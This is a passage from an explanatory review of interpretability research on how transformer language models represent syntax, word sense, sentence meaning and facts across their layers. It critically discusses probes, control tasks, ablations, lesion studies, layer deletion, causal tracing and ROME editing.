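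They checked the effect with two tests. In one, they trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's template. In the other, they looked for a sentence's paraphrase among all the paraphrases and counted a success if its vector was among the three most similar to the sentence's. Each figure below comes from whichever layer did best.

| Removed from the sentence vector | Template accuracy | Paraphrase recall |
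|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Its syntax centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Its semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| A random syntax centroid | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| A random semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.83 |

With the syntax centroid removed, the classifier identified no more than a tenth of the templates at any layer. Removing a random centroid lowered accuracy by only four points, so the larger drop depended on removing the centroid of the right template. Meaning was harder to remove. Even without the semantic centroid, the search found the correct paraphrase for about two-thirds of the sentences, possibly because English paraphrases often share words, such as "rules" in the example above, that an average of foreign translations may not capture.

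The ablations also lowered the neighbour scores, and the semantic ablation did so mainly in the central layers. The control was less clear-cut here than in the table, because with concatenated tokens, subtracting the wrong syntax centroid also had a strong effect in the middle layers. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni do not explain this effect.

Removing meaning barely changed the similarity between syntax twins, but removing syntax lowered the similarity between paraphrases. The paper suggests that removing syntax may also remove information about a noun's position relative to a verb, which affects the sentence's meaning. That is plausible, but paraphrase recall rose from 0.85 to 0.90 when syntax was removed, which points the other way. Similarity and recall give conflicting evidence on whether meaning depends on syntax in these vectors, and I would not put much weight on either.

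The two centroids together account for at most about 40% of a vector's squared length in the central layers. Syntax has the larger share in the first layers and meaning in the central ones. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni found broadly the same results in two much smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b. But in Gemma3-12b the similarity between paraphrases rose earlier and then dipped, so the location of meaning varies even among recent models.

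### The sense of a word and the meaning of a sentence

Paraphrases test the meaning of whole sentences. The sense of a single word follows a different pattern across the layers, at least in Llama 2. In *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested the 32-layer version of Llama 2 on a benchmark called Word in Context. Each item has two texts that share a word, such as "bank", and the task is to decide whether the word has the same sense in both. They measured the cosine similarity between the word's hidden states in the two texts, which is high when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. If it exceeded a cut-off, they counted the answer as "same sense". They chose a separate cut-off for each layer using 638 items and tested it on 1,400 others. Guessing gets 50% of answers right, and people get 80% right.

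In a decoder-only model, later words cannot influence the hidden states of earlier ones, so the hidden state of "bank" in "the bank of the river" contains no information from "river". Liu and colleagues therefore also gave the model each text twice in a row and used the hidden state of "bank" in the second copy, which can draw on the whole first copy. In a third version, they prompted the model to give the meaning of "bank" in one word and used the hidden state of the prompt's final colon.

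| Model and input | Best layer | Relative depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, plain text | 11 of 32 | 34% | 63.6% |
| Llama 2, text repeated | 8 of 32 | 25% | 68.1% |
| Llama 2, prompt | 21 of 32 | 66% | 72.7% |
| BERT-large, plain text | 22 of 24 | 92% | 71.0% |

Repeating the text helped verbs most, raising their accuracy from 58.7% to 65.6%. Liu and colleagues point out that 19.2% of the target verbs are at the start of a sentence, compared with 14.3% of the nouns, and that a left-to-right model has no context there.

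Other papers tend to simplify these results. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation in Transformer Language Models* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a peak around layers 6 to 8. Layer 6 was best only for plain text without standardisation, which corrects for the tendency of a layer's vectors to point in similar directions. Also without standardisation, layer 9 was best for repeated text and layer 28 for the prompt. A safer summary is that a word's own hidden state in Llama 2 reflects its sense best between about a fifth and a third of the way up the layers.

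For word sense, BERT follows the order and Llama 2 nearly reverses it. Their training tasks may explain the difference. BERT learns to restore a masked word at that word's own position, so the word's sense remains useful there through the last layer. Llama 2 has to use the hidden state of "bank" to predict the next word, perhaps "of", so in the later layers information about "bank" may be replaced by information about what follows.

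To test this, Liu and colleagues used the hidden state of "the" in the second copy of "the bank of the river", where the model should be predicting "bank". Accuracy on the sense of "bank" kept rising with depth, as it did for the colon in the prompt. The upper layers of Llama 2 do contain information about word sense, but it is mostly about the next word, so a researcher who looks only at the hidden states of the word itself would conclude that its sense fades.

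Research on other decoder-only models supports the rise and fall, though not the exact depth. According to Marques and colleagues, Scott and colleagues (2026) studied ambiguous words in GPT-2-Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The hidden states for a word's two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and came together again by the last layers, even as the models' predictions continued to diverge.

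Sentence meaning peaks later than word sense, probably because it takes more steps to compute. A word's sense often depends on one or two neighbours. "River" is enough to settle the sense of "bank", and attention could bring that information over in a single layer. To give "We must carefully observe the rules" nearly the same vector as its paraphrase, a model has to combine all the words, represent who must do what, and drop the differences in wording and order.

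Another possible explanation is the choice of tokens. The paraphrase comparison used the last tokens of each sentence, which have most of the sentence to their left and whose content is still relevant to what comes next. Neither explanation has direct experimental support. The two studies also used different models and very different measures. One applied a cut-off to the similarity of two words, while the other used neighbour ranks among 2,000 sentences.

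### Which word it is, and which form

A model's hidden states must distinguish "walked" from other words before the model can represent its sense. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) traced this more basic information through 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. They trained probes for a word's lexeme and its inflection. The lexeme is the dictionary word behind a word's forms, so "walk" and "walked" have the same one. The inflection is the word's grammatical form, such as the past tense in "walked" and "jumped".

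In English, linear probes identified the lexeme with 0.8 to 1.0 accuracy in the first layers, and accuracy fell with depth in every family of models. The fall was steepest in encoder models and most gradual in large decoder-only ones. In Turkish, average accuracy across the models tested fell from 0.95 to 0.25. Accuracy for inflection hardly changed, staying near 0.9 to 1.0 in English from the first layer to the last.

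BERT belongs to the group that lost the most information about lexemes, but it can still have a late peak for word sense because the tasks differ. A hidden state can separate two senses of the same word even when it may no longer be enough to identify which of several thousand words it belongs to.

Li and Subramani also checked whether their probes had merely memorised the vocabulary. They gave every word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. Selectivity, the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones, was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for lexemes, so the lexeme probes learned arbitrary labels about as well as real ones. The early layers evidently make it easy to recognise a particular word form, but the high lexeme accuracy there is not evidence that they group "walk" with "walked".

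Li and Subramani acknowledge that the contrast between lexeme and inflection may come partly from a difference in difficulty. There are thousands of lexemes and only a few inflections, and rare words caused most of the errors. Inflection is also often visible in the spelling, as in the "-ed" of "walked", so its survival to the last layer is weak evidence that larger structures survive too.

In the middle layers, the probes identified lexemes with an accuracy of 0.6 to 0.9 when given the full hidden state, but only 0.2 to 0.4 when given just the output of the attention heads. Since each layer adds to the running vector, much of what a probe finds about a word's identity in the middle layers is probably left over from lower ones.

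Grammar also came first during training. Li and Subramani probed versions of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9b saved during training and found that inflection was already easy to decode in the earliest ones, while information about lexemes continued to change. In Pythia-6.9b, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni found that syntax centroids accounted for up to about half of the vectors' squared length very early in training, and that the semantic centroids' share grew later. This order in training doesn't imply the same order across layers, because a model could learn grammar first and still represent it in every layer.

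### How a sentence's structure builds up

Inflection and word classes are properties of single words, while *Derivational Probing* studied the links between words. It found small phrases at lower layers of BERT than the structure of the whole clause. It combined the structural probe with the expected layer, so the depth of a structure is the average position of the layers that increase the share of its links the probe gets right.

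In "The concert caused a major stir", the links inside the small phrases connect "the" to "concert", and "a" and "major" to "stir". The links of the overall structure connect "caused" to "concert" and to "stir". A model might get the small phrases right first, the overall structure first, or both at about the same depth. BERT gets the phrases right first, but when the small and medium versions of GPT-2 were tested on 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, the expected layers for phrases and for the overall structure were close together.

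GPT-2 is an old model, but it shares the left-to-right design of current chatbots, so this is a reason, though not a strong one, to avoid extending BERT's order to them. The reason isn't strong because the method suits models that have the whole sentence available at every position. When GPT-2 processes "concert", it has no access to the later word "caused", and it may build structure from one token to the next in a way that comparing layers can't detect.

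*Derivational Probing* also linked this timing to grammatical errors in BERT. It tested sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", where the singular "architect" stands between the plural subject and its verb. It compared the probability of each sentence with that of a version with the wrong verb form, here "avoids". BERT-base gave the correct sentence the higher probability in 984 of 1,000 cases, and BERT-large did so in 983. When BERT-base failed, it tended to form the overall structure earlier than when it succeeded, whereas BERT-large formed it later. The paper infers that there is a best depth for combining the parts of a sentence. The evidence for this is thin, because there were 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models showed opposite patterns.

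### Word order in the late layers

If syntax becomes harder to decode after the middle layers, it may have faded, or the model may store it differently. Training and testing each probe on the same layer doesn't show which happened, so Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues trained a probe on some layers and tested it on others (*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, 2026).

They used Greek because its case endings mark who does what, so a writer can put the verb before the subject without changing the meaning. In Greek, both "Anna saw the dog" and "saw Anna the dog" are normal sentences. The researchers varied this order inside relative clauses, keeping the words the same, and called the subject-first version "canonical". Their main model was Llama-Krikri-8B, a Greek and English model based on Llama 3.1, and their main test set had 128 sentences.

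Separate probes for each layer decoded word order best in the middle layers and performed close to chance in the last ones. Probes trained on any layer from about 5 to 19 also worked on many other layers, which suggests that this part of the model stores word order in a common format. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 had an AUROC significantly below 0.5 on a run of early layers, so it tended to rank the two word orders the wrong way round. If the information had simply faded, the AUROC would have been near 0.5. The weights of the single-layer probes also changed sign around layer 22, so features that had indicated the verb-first order now indicated the canonical one.

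Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that the late layers recode syntax towards the canonical order. As evidence, they report that the late-layer probe classified 99.3% of the verb-first sentences as canonical when they tested it on early layers. But the probe gave nearly every sentence that label, including 98.0% of the canonical ones, and its accuracy was 49.3%.

A change of scale and sign alone could produce this pattern. Suppose the probe relies on a single number. In the late layers, canonical sentences average 3.4 and verb-first ones 3.0, so the probe learns to classify anything above 3.2 as canonical. In the early layers, canonical sentences average 5.0 and verb-first ones 5.4. The probe would classify all of them as canonical and score the verb-first ones as more canonical, even though no layer had turned one word order into the other.

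The choice of features is another reason for caution. A hidden state in a model of this type has 4,096 entries for each token, but Zacharopoulos and colleagues reduced each sentence at each layer to four numbers: the mean, the variance, the skewness (how lopsided the values are) and the kurtosis (how common extreme values are). Word order might still be decodable from the full hidden states of the last layers after it has disappeared from these four statistics. The sign change is also hard to interpret because it occurs in the layers where the probes are losing accuracy, and a probe's weights mean little when it barely works.

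The reversal recurred with 1,024 sentences and in two other Greek-tuned models, so the format probably changes in the late layers. The direction of that change is less certain. Zacharopoulos and colleagues note that the canonical order is also the more frequent one in this design, and they did not intervene on the late layers to test their explanation.

A change in how syntax is stored from layer to layer would not contradict the findings for other models. Li and Subramani trained a new probe at every layer, and the comparison of syntax twins in DeepSeek-V3 used representations of both sentences from the same layer. Either method could give high scores at every layer even if layers 10 and 25 stored syntax differently.

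### Strongest layers by property

Of the studies in the table, only the one on DeepSeek-V3 compares grammar with sentence meaning in the same model.

| Property | Model | Strongest layers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax of various kinds | Mostly BERT and its variants | Middle | Review of 56 probing studies (Graichen and colleagues) |
| Word-class template | DeepSeek-V3 | High at all layers | Neighbour ranks of syntax twins (*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*) |
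| Sentence meaning | DeepSeek-V3 | Central | Neighbour ranks of paraphrases (same study) |
| Word sense | Llama 2 | 8 to 11 of 32, at the word itself | Cosine similarity (Liu and colleagues) |
| Word sense | BERT-large | 22 of 24 | Cosine similarity (same study) |
| Lexeme | 25 models | Earliest | Linear probes (Li and Subramani) |
| Inflection | 25 models | High at all layers | Linear probes (same study) |
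| Overall clause structure | BERT | Above those for small phrases | Structural probe and expected layer (*Derivational Probing*) |
| Overall clause structure | GPT-2 | About the same as for small phrases | Structural probe and expected layer (same study) |
| Greek word order | Llama-Krikri-8B | Middle | Probes on four summary statistics (Zacharopoulos and colleagues) |

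## Does a layer use the information that a probe finds in it?

A probe can find information that the model does not use. Suppose that one number in a model's hidden states is 1 for every noun and 0 for every other word, and that all later layers multiply this number by zero. A probe for nouns would be right every time, yet setting the number to 0 for every word would not change the output. Real models are unlikely to contain such a simple case, but in 2020 Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode linguistic properties even when their training task does not require them.

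A probe's success may also come more from the probe than from the model. The probe could memorise that "parcel" is a noun, and it would then need only a hidden state from which it can identify the word.

### Control tasks

To check for memorisation, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random word class out of 45, and kept it the same in every sentence. "Parcel" might become a past-tense verb and "ran" a preposition. No rule of grammar helps with such labels, so a probe has to learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on the real and the random labels and took the difference:

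$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

They applied this to ELMo, and to a network with random weights that processed ELMo's word vectors. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Hidden states | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
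| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Random network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The two probes look equally good at identifying word class from layer 1, but the neural-network probe learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones. For dependencies, one neural-network probe did slightly better on random links (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Layer 1 is 0.6 points ahead of layer 2 on accuracy but 5.4 points behind it on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe uses the fact that words are easier to recognise in layer 1, which is closer to the embeddings. An early layer's small lead on word class may therefore come from words being easier to tell apart there, which would make grammar seem to come first.

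Control tasks test a probe on random labels, but a high score can be partly due to the model, because each label depends on a word's identity and hidden states contain that information. *Probing via Prompting* therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. It reports that a trained prompt scored 74.48% on random word classes, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure, the prompt was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite.

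Researchers still use this idea, with controls suited to the question they are studying. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state copied from a chain of reasoning will recover a correct answer. States from early positions in the chain succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among hidden states from the same position. The real probes' AUROC is higher than that of these controls by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

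Even a perfectly selective probe can find information that the model doesn't use, such as a number that later layers multiply by zero.

### Removing a property and watching the output

If a model uses word class to predict words, its predictions should get worse when information about word class is removed from its hidden states. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on the 12-layer version of BERT. The researchers trained a linear classifier for word class, then used a projection to remove the directions it relied on from the hidden states. A new classifier can often still find word class in what is left, so they repeated both steps until a classifier did no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. Subtracting a centroid from DeepSeek-V3's sentence vectors is a similar method with only one step.

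Each round removes as many directions as the property has labels, and a hidden state in BERT has only 768 numbers. Removing several hundred directions would damage almost any prediction, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. With nothing removed, BERT predicts about 94% of the words correctly, which is high because in this version of the test it can see the word it has to predict.

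| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Fine word classes | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Coarse word classes | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Entities | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
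| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a model carries without using, at least at this point. A probe detects them far better than the 59% that guessing would achieve, yet removing them slightly improves predictions. Removing word classes harms BERT's predictions much more than removing random directions does, so its predictions do depend on the removed word-class directions.

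Elazar and colleagues also conclude, on poor evidence, that dependencies are important for word prediction. Removing 738 random directions destroys most of BERT's ability. When they masked the word, as in BERT's training, removing dependency information and removing random directions both left exactly 4.67% of predictions correct. By their own rule, there is no evidence of use when a random control does as much harm. The test failed because almost nothing of the hidden state remained, so whether BERT uses dependencies is still an open question.

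Removing word-class information reduced accuracy most on small grammatical words. With masked words, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" in one sentence, and from "of" to "say" in another. The difference between determiners and nouns makes sense because word class narrows a missing determiner to a few candidates, whereas thousands of nouns might fit a gap for a noun.

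Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the harm done by removing the property (a rank correlation of 0.085, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the properties in the same order). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the model uses the information.

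They then removed properties from one layer at a time and let the later layers run. When the words were visible, removing word class did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, where performance fell by 41 points, although probes could read word class at every layer with over 80% accuracy. Tenney and colleagues had placed word class near the bottom of their pipeline. When the words were masked, removing word class did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, while probes read it accurately only towards the top. Removing entity information did the most harm at layer 11 with visible words and at layer 4 with masked ones. So even in one small model, the layer where a property matters depends on whether the word is visible.

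Linear removal does not remove a property completely. After Elazar and colleagues erased word class at one layer, later layers could often recover it, and when the words were visible, they recovered it better if the erasure was in the first seven layers. A small effect at an early layer may therefore mean that the model rebuilt the property, not that it had no use for it. A large effect can also mislead, because removing one property can remove some of a related one, as with word position and grammatical role. As a check, Elazar and colleagues gave back the correct labels and retrained the prediction step, which restored performance for most properties but not for dependencies.

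### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared whole models to test whether those with more decodable syntax are better at grammar. They tested 21 decoder-only models, seven encoder models and four versions of T5, which combines the two designs. The largest models, including Llama 3.1 8B, had 8 billion parameters.

For each model they trained the structural probe of Hewitt and Manning at every layer and kept the best one, which for most models was in the first half. They added a variant of that probe that first rotates the hidden states (the orthogonal probe) and a third type that picks out the word each word depends on. As the grammar test they used BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs like the one with "themselves" and "herself". Agarwal and colleagues then fitted a straight line across the 32 models:

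$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{probe score}$$

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

The first slope means that a model whose probe finds 10 percentage points more of the links would score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. Adjusted R² is the share of the differences between models that the line accounts for, after a correction that can make it negative. It is never above 5% here, and no slope is statistically significant. The structural probe's slope was slightly negative for subject-verb agreement, where one would most expect a connection with syntax trees.

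Only one of BLiMP's 13 groups of phenomena, the agreement of words like "themselves" with what they refer to, showed a significant correlation (adjusted R² of 0.27 and 0.36 for the first two probes). Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because their control probe significantly predicted how well models handle irregular word forms. They had trained that probe on how similar words are regardless of context, which has little to do with sentence structure.

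They also looked at single links, such as the one between a verb and its subject, which a model should need to choose between "avoid" and "avoids". They compared whether the probe found the relevant link with whether the model chose the right sentence. In three of four difficult test sets, both succeeded or both failed in only 40–60% of cases for most models. If a probe and a model were each right 60% of the time, independently of each other, they would match in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases.

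This is good evidence against treating a probe score as a measure of grammatical ability, but weaker evidence about whether a model uses the information the probe finds. A model might rely on a few features of the subject and never need the rest of the tree that the probe tries to recover. The 32 models also differ in many ways that affect BLiMP scores, and Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on any of them. Still, Graichen and colleagues report a similar mismatch. In their review, 85% of 147 probing studies recovered syntax successfully, with no substantial differences between phenomena, but the models' performance on those phenomena differs clearly.

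### Damaging one matrix at a time

Neurologists have long inferred what a part of the brain does from the language problems, or aphasias, that follow an injury to it. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to five models of about one billion parameters: two versions each of Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, which have 16 layers, and one of Gemma 3, which has 26.

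They damaged seven kinds of weight matrix. Four belong to the attention part: the query and key matrices, the value matrix, which determines what to take from the attended tokens, and the output matrix, which writes the result into the running vector. The other three (gate, up and down) make up the feed-forward part in these models. Each lesion affected one matrix in one layer and set a random share *s* of its entries to zero:

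$$\widetilde{W} = W \odot M, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } s \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-s \end{cases}$$

where ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and *s* is 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. At 25%, a matrix with a million entries loses about 250,000 of them.

Every damaged model then answered 20 prompts. These included requests to describe something, recall a memory, or repeat a word or sentence, as well as questions such as "Do you cut grass with an axe?" Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, checked each of the 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms from a battery inspired by clinical aphasia tests. One model with a damaged gate matrix kept calling the tool for cutting a "kneec", which counts as a sound-based error. Another, with a damaged key matrix, wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over.

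Damage to feed-forward matrices produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of outputs, and damage to attention matrices did so in 56.8%. The two kinds of damage differed more reliably in their mix of symptoms than in this overall rate. Feed-forward damage led more often to unclear meaning and drifting off topic.

To compare depths, Roll and colleagues used only the lesions of 75% and 100%. Three syntactic symptoms peaked with damage to the very first layers: missing word endings, missing function words, and short, simplified utterances. Several semantic symptoms, including unclear meaning, invented words and wrong words of related meaning, came mostly from damage to the first half of the layers. Malformed words and halting, self-correcting sentences peaked with damage around 60% of the way through the model. Beyond about 70% of the depth, lesions had almost no effect on any symptom.

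In the depth map, syntactic symptoms peak in earlier layers than semantic ones, and both peak early. But the map rescales each symptom to its own minimum and maximum, so a rare symptom stands out as much as a common one. Syntactic symptoms appeared at an average rate of only 1.1%, and semantic ones at 4.4%. In longer answers, undamaged models showed nearly the same rates as damaged ones (1.1% against 1.3% for syntactic symptoms, and 4.4% against 4.3% for semantic ones). The average lesion had almost no effect, so the peaks must come from a minority of harmful lesions. Roll and colleagues call the depth maps exploratory.

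The scoring is another weak point. A second AI scorer, Gemma 4, agreed with Gemini on 93.6% of the judgements it repeated, but much of that agreement could be chance because most symptoms are absent from most outputs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With a Qwen model as the scorer, kappa was 0.03. Roll and colleagues found that the broad contrast between attention and feed-forward damage survived several changes of scoring method, but the individual symptoms, which the depth results depend on, did not hold up as well.

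It is also unclear whether the results carry over to larger models. In Qwen2.5-7B, damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Roll and colleagues had to damage several layers at once to produce any, and the contrast between the two parts then returned. The rate of repetition loops was 41% with a quarter of the gate weights removed and 2% with the same damage to key matrices. In a 3-billion-parameter model, a small test of sentence pairs did find an early weak spot. Zeroing 75% of the gate matrix at layer 7 lowered accuracy by 52.5 points on syntax and 30 points on meaning. This result comes from one matrix at one of the three layers tested, with 70 test items.

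### Deleting and swapping layers

A cruder intervention removes a whole layer. Because each layer only adds to the running vector, a model can skip one and pass the vector on unchanged. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) skipped each layer in turn in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and in a second experiment swapped neighbouring layers. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token, without retraining.

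The exceptions were the first layer, which was catastrophic to delete or move in every model, and the last two, which were similarly harmful to swap in Pythia but not in GPT-2. Swapping neighbouring middle layers did even less harm than deleting one, so their exact order seems to matter little. This is hard to reconcile with a strict pipeline in which each layer needs the result of the one before.

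From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

1. In the first layers, attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and the model joins pieces of words and names into units. They call this detokenization.
2. Up to about the middle, the model builds features of the text. Early exit shows little progress towards the next token here.
3. From about the middle, it turns these features into predictions. Units of the feed-forward part that raise the probability of particular tokens become more common, and peak at about 85% of depth.
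4. In the last layers, units that lower the probability of particular tokens predominate, which sharpens the prediction or tones down excessive confidence.

The second stage resembles the old rule, since Lad and colleagues describe a shift from shallow syntactic features to richer semantic ones. However, they take that shift from earlier literature, and their own experiments did not measure syntax or meaning. They add that the boundaries are fuzzy and that individual tokens may follow a different course. Graichen and colleagues (2026) also interpret the stages as a gradual, overlapping change instead of separate modules.

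The finding about the first layer suggests another explanation for the syntactic symptoms in the lesion study. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as more an extension of the embedding than a normal layer. If damage there garbles the model's representations of words, everything computed from them is affected, including grammar. In one of Roll and colleagues' examples, a Gemma model wrote only "the. the. the." after they removed its first gate matrix. The scorer marked this as a short and simplified utterance, which counts as a syntactic symptom, but it is weak evidence of where the model handles syntax.

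The two studies seem to disagree about the last layers, which mattered in Pythia but not in the lesion study. Roll and colleagues damaged one matrix at a time and counted only visible symptoms. Lad and colleagues moved whole layers and measured changes in the probabilities, which can shift a lot before a sentence looks odd.

### Why probes point to the middle and lesions to the start

Probes usually find syntax most easily in the middle layers, and DeepSeek-V3's representations of paraphrases were most alike in its central layers. Lesions, however, do the most damage in layers near the start. These results are compatible because a probe at layer 16, for example, reads the sum of all updates so far, whereas a lesion there removes only that layer's own contribution, or part of it.

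If layer 2 marked "senators" as the subject of the sentence, and layers 10 to 16 each made the mark a little easier to read, a probe would do best at layer 16. Yet deleting layer 16 would have little effect, because the mark and six of the seven improvements would remain, while deleting layer 2 would remove the mark for every later layer. Removing all seven improvements might harm the model's performance even if removing any one would not. This could also be why lesions in the 7-billion-parameter model had no effect until they covered several layers.

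Lad and colleagues point out that other components may compensate for a missing one, so a harmless deletion does not prove that the deleted layer did nothing. Damage can also change a model's behaviour without making information harder to decode. In a side test by Roll and colleagues, lesions changed the accuracy of coarse linear probes by less than 2%.

### What each result lets one say about a layer

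For a model with 32 layers, claims about word class at layer 16 might rest on any of the following.

| Result | Justified claim | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts word class well | Word class is decodable after layer 16 | Layer 16 computes or uses it |
| The probe does much worse on random labels | The probe does more than memorise words | The model needs the information |
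| Removing word class harms predictions far more than removing random directions | Later steps use the removed directions | They use word class and nothing correlated with it |
| Removing it does no harm | Predictions on this test do not need those directions | The model does not use word class anywhere |
| Damaging or deleting layer 16 causes grammatical errors | The rest of the model depends on what layer 16 adds | Layer 16 is where grammar is located |
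| Deleting layer 16 changes little | The model can do without that layer alone | The layer normally does nothing |

The strongest evidence would combine, in the same model, a selective probe, a removal that changes the specific predictions the property should affect, and a random control that leaves those predictions unchanged. Few studies combine all three. Graichen and colleagues report that 81% of the methods used in research on syntax are purely observational. Studies of factual recall use interventions more often, but a classifier that detects signs of a false answer in layer 16 is a probe, and its accuracy alone supports only the claim in the first row.

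## Where does a model recall a fact, and what goes wrong when the answer is false?

A good language model continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to get it from its weights. The answer also has to reach the hidden state of "downtown", because the model predicts the next word from there. Nearly all the evidence on factual recall, much of it from interventions, comes from prompts like this one, which give a subject (the Space Needle) and a relation (its location) and have a short answer.

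### Bringing back the answer with one hidden state

The best-known early method is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran each prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, they recorded every hidden state and the probability of the correct answer.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, so that the model usually lost the answer.
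3. In the third run, they added the same noise but put back one clean hidden state, for one token at one layer, and let the later layers continue from there.

The indirect effect of a hidden state is the probability that it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{noise, one state restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noise}}(\text{Seattle})$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring one state raised the corrupted run's probability to 0.301, that state's indirect effect would be 0.30.

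Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring hidden states at two places recovered a good part of this loss. One, unsurprisingly, was the last token of the prompt in the last layers. The other was the last token of the subject (the end of "Needle") in the middle layers. Restoring that one state at layer 15 (31% relative depth) recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring only the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention outputs recovered up to 1.6.

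Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall what the model has memorised about a subject, and that attention in higher layers copies it to the last token. To test this, they tried to change a single fact by editing a single matrix. Their method, ROME, treats the second matrix *W* of a feed-forward part as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key *k*<sub>∗</sub> is a vector that stands for the Space Needle, and the value *v*<sub>∗</sub> is an output that makes the model say "Paris". The edit is

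$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that } \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

where Λ is proportional to the difference between the new value and the old output, and *C*, estimated from ordinary text, keeps the effect on other keys small. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edits worked 99.8% of the time. That looked like strong support for the idea that the model stores facts in these layers.

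### From the subject to the answer in three steps

Causal tracing identifies hidden states that can restore an answer, but it doesn't show how the information reaches the output. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied that route by blocking it. The study used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and about as many for GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. It describes recall in three steps.

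First, early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the representation of its last token. Geva and colleagues applied early exit to this token and took the 50 highest-scoring vocabulary tokens. For "Iron Man", those at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "armor". The share of the 50 that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the feed-forward updates in ten consecutive early layers cut this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

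Second, information about the relation reaches the last token. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the words outside the subject, the probability of the correct answer fell by 35–45%. Attention to these words mattered in earlier layers than attention to the subject did.

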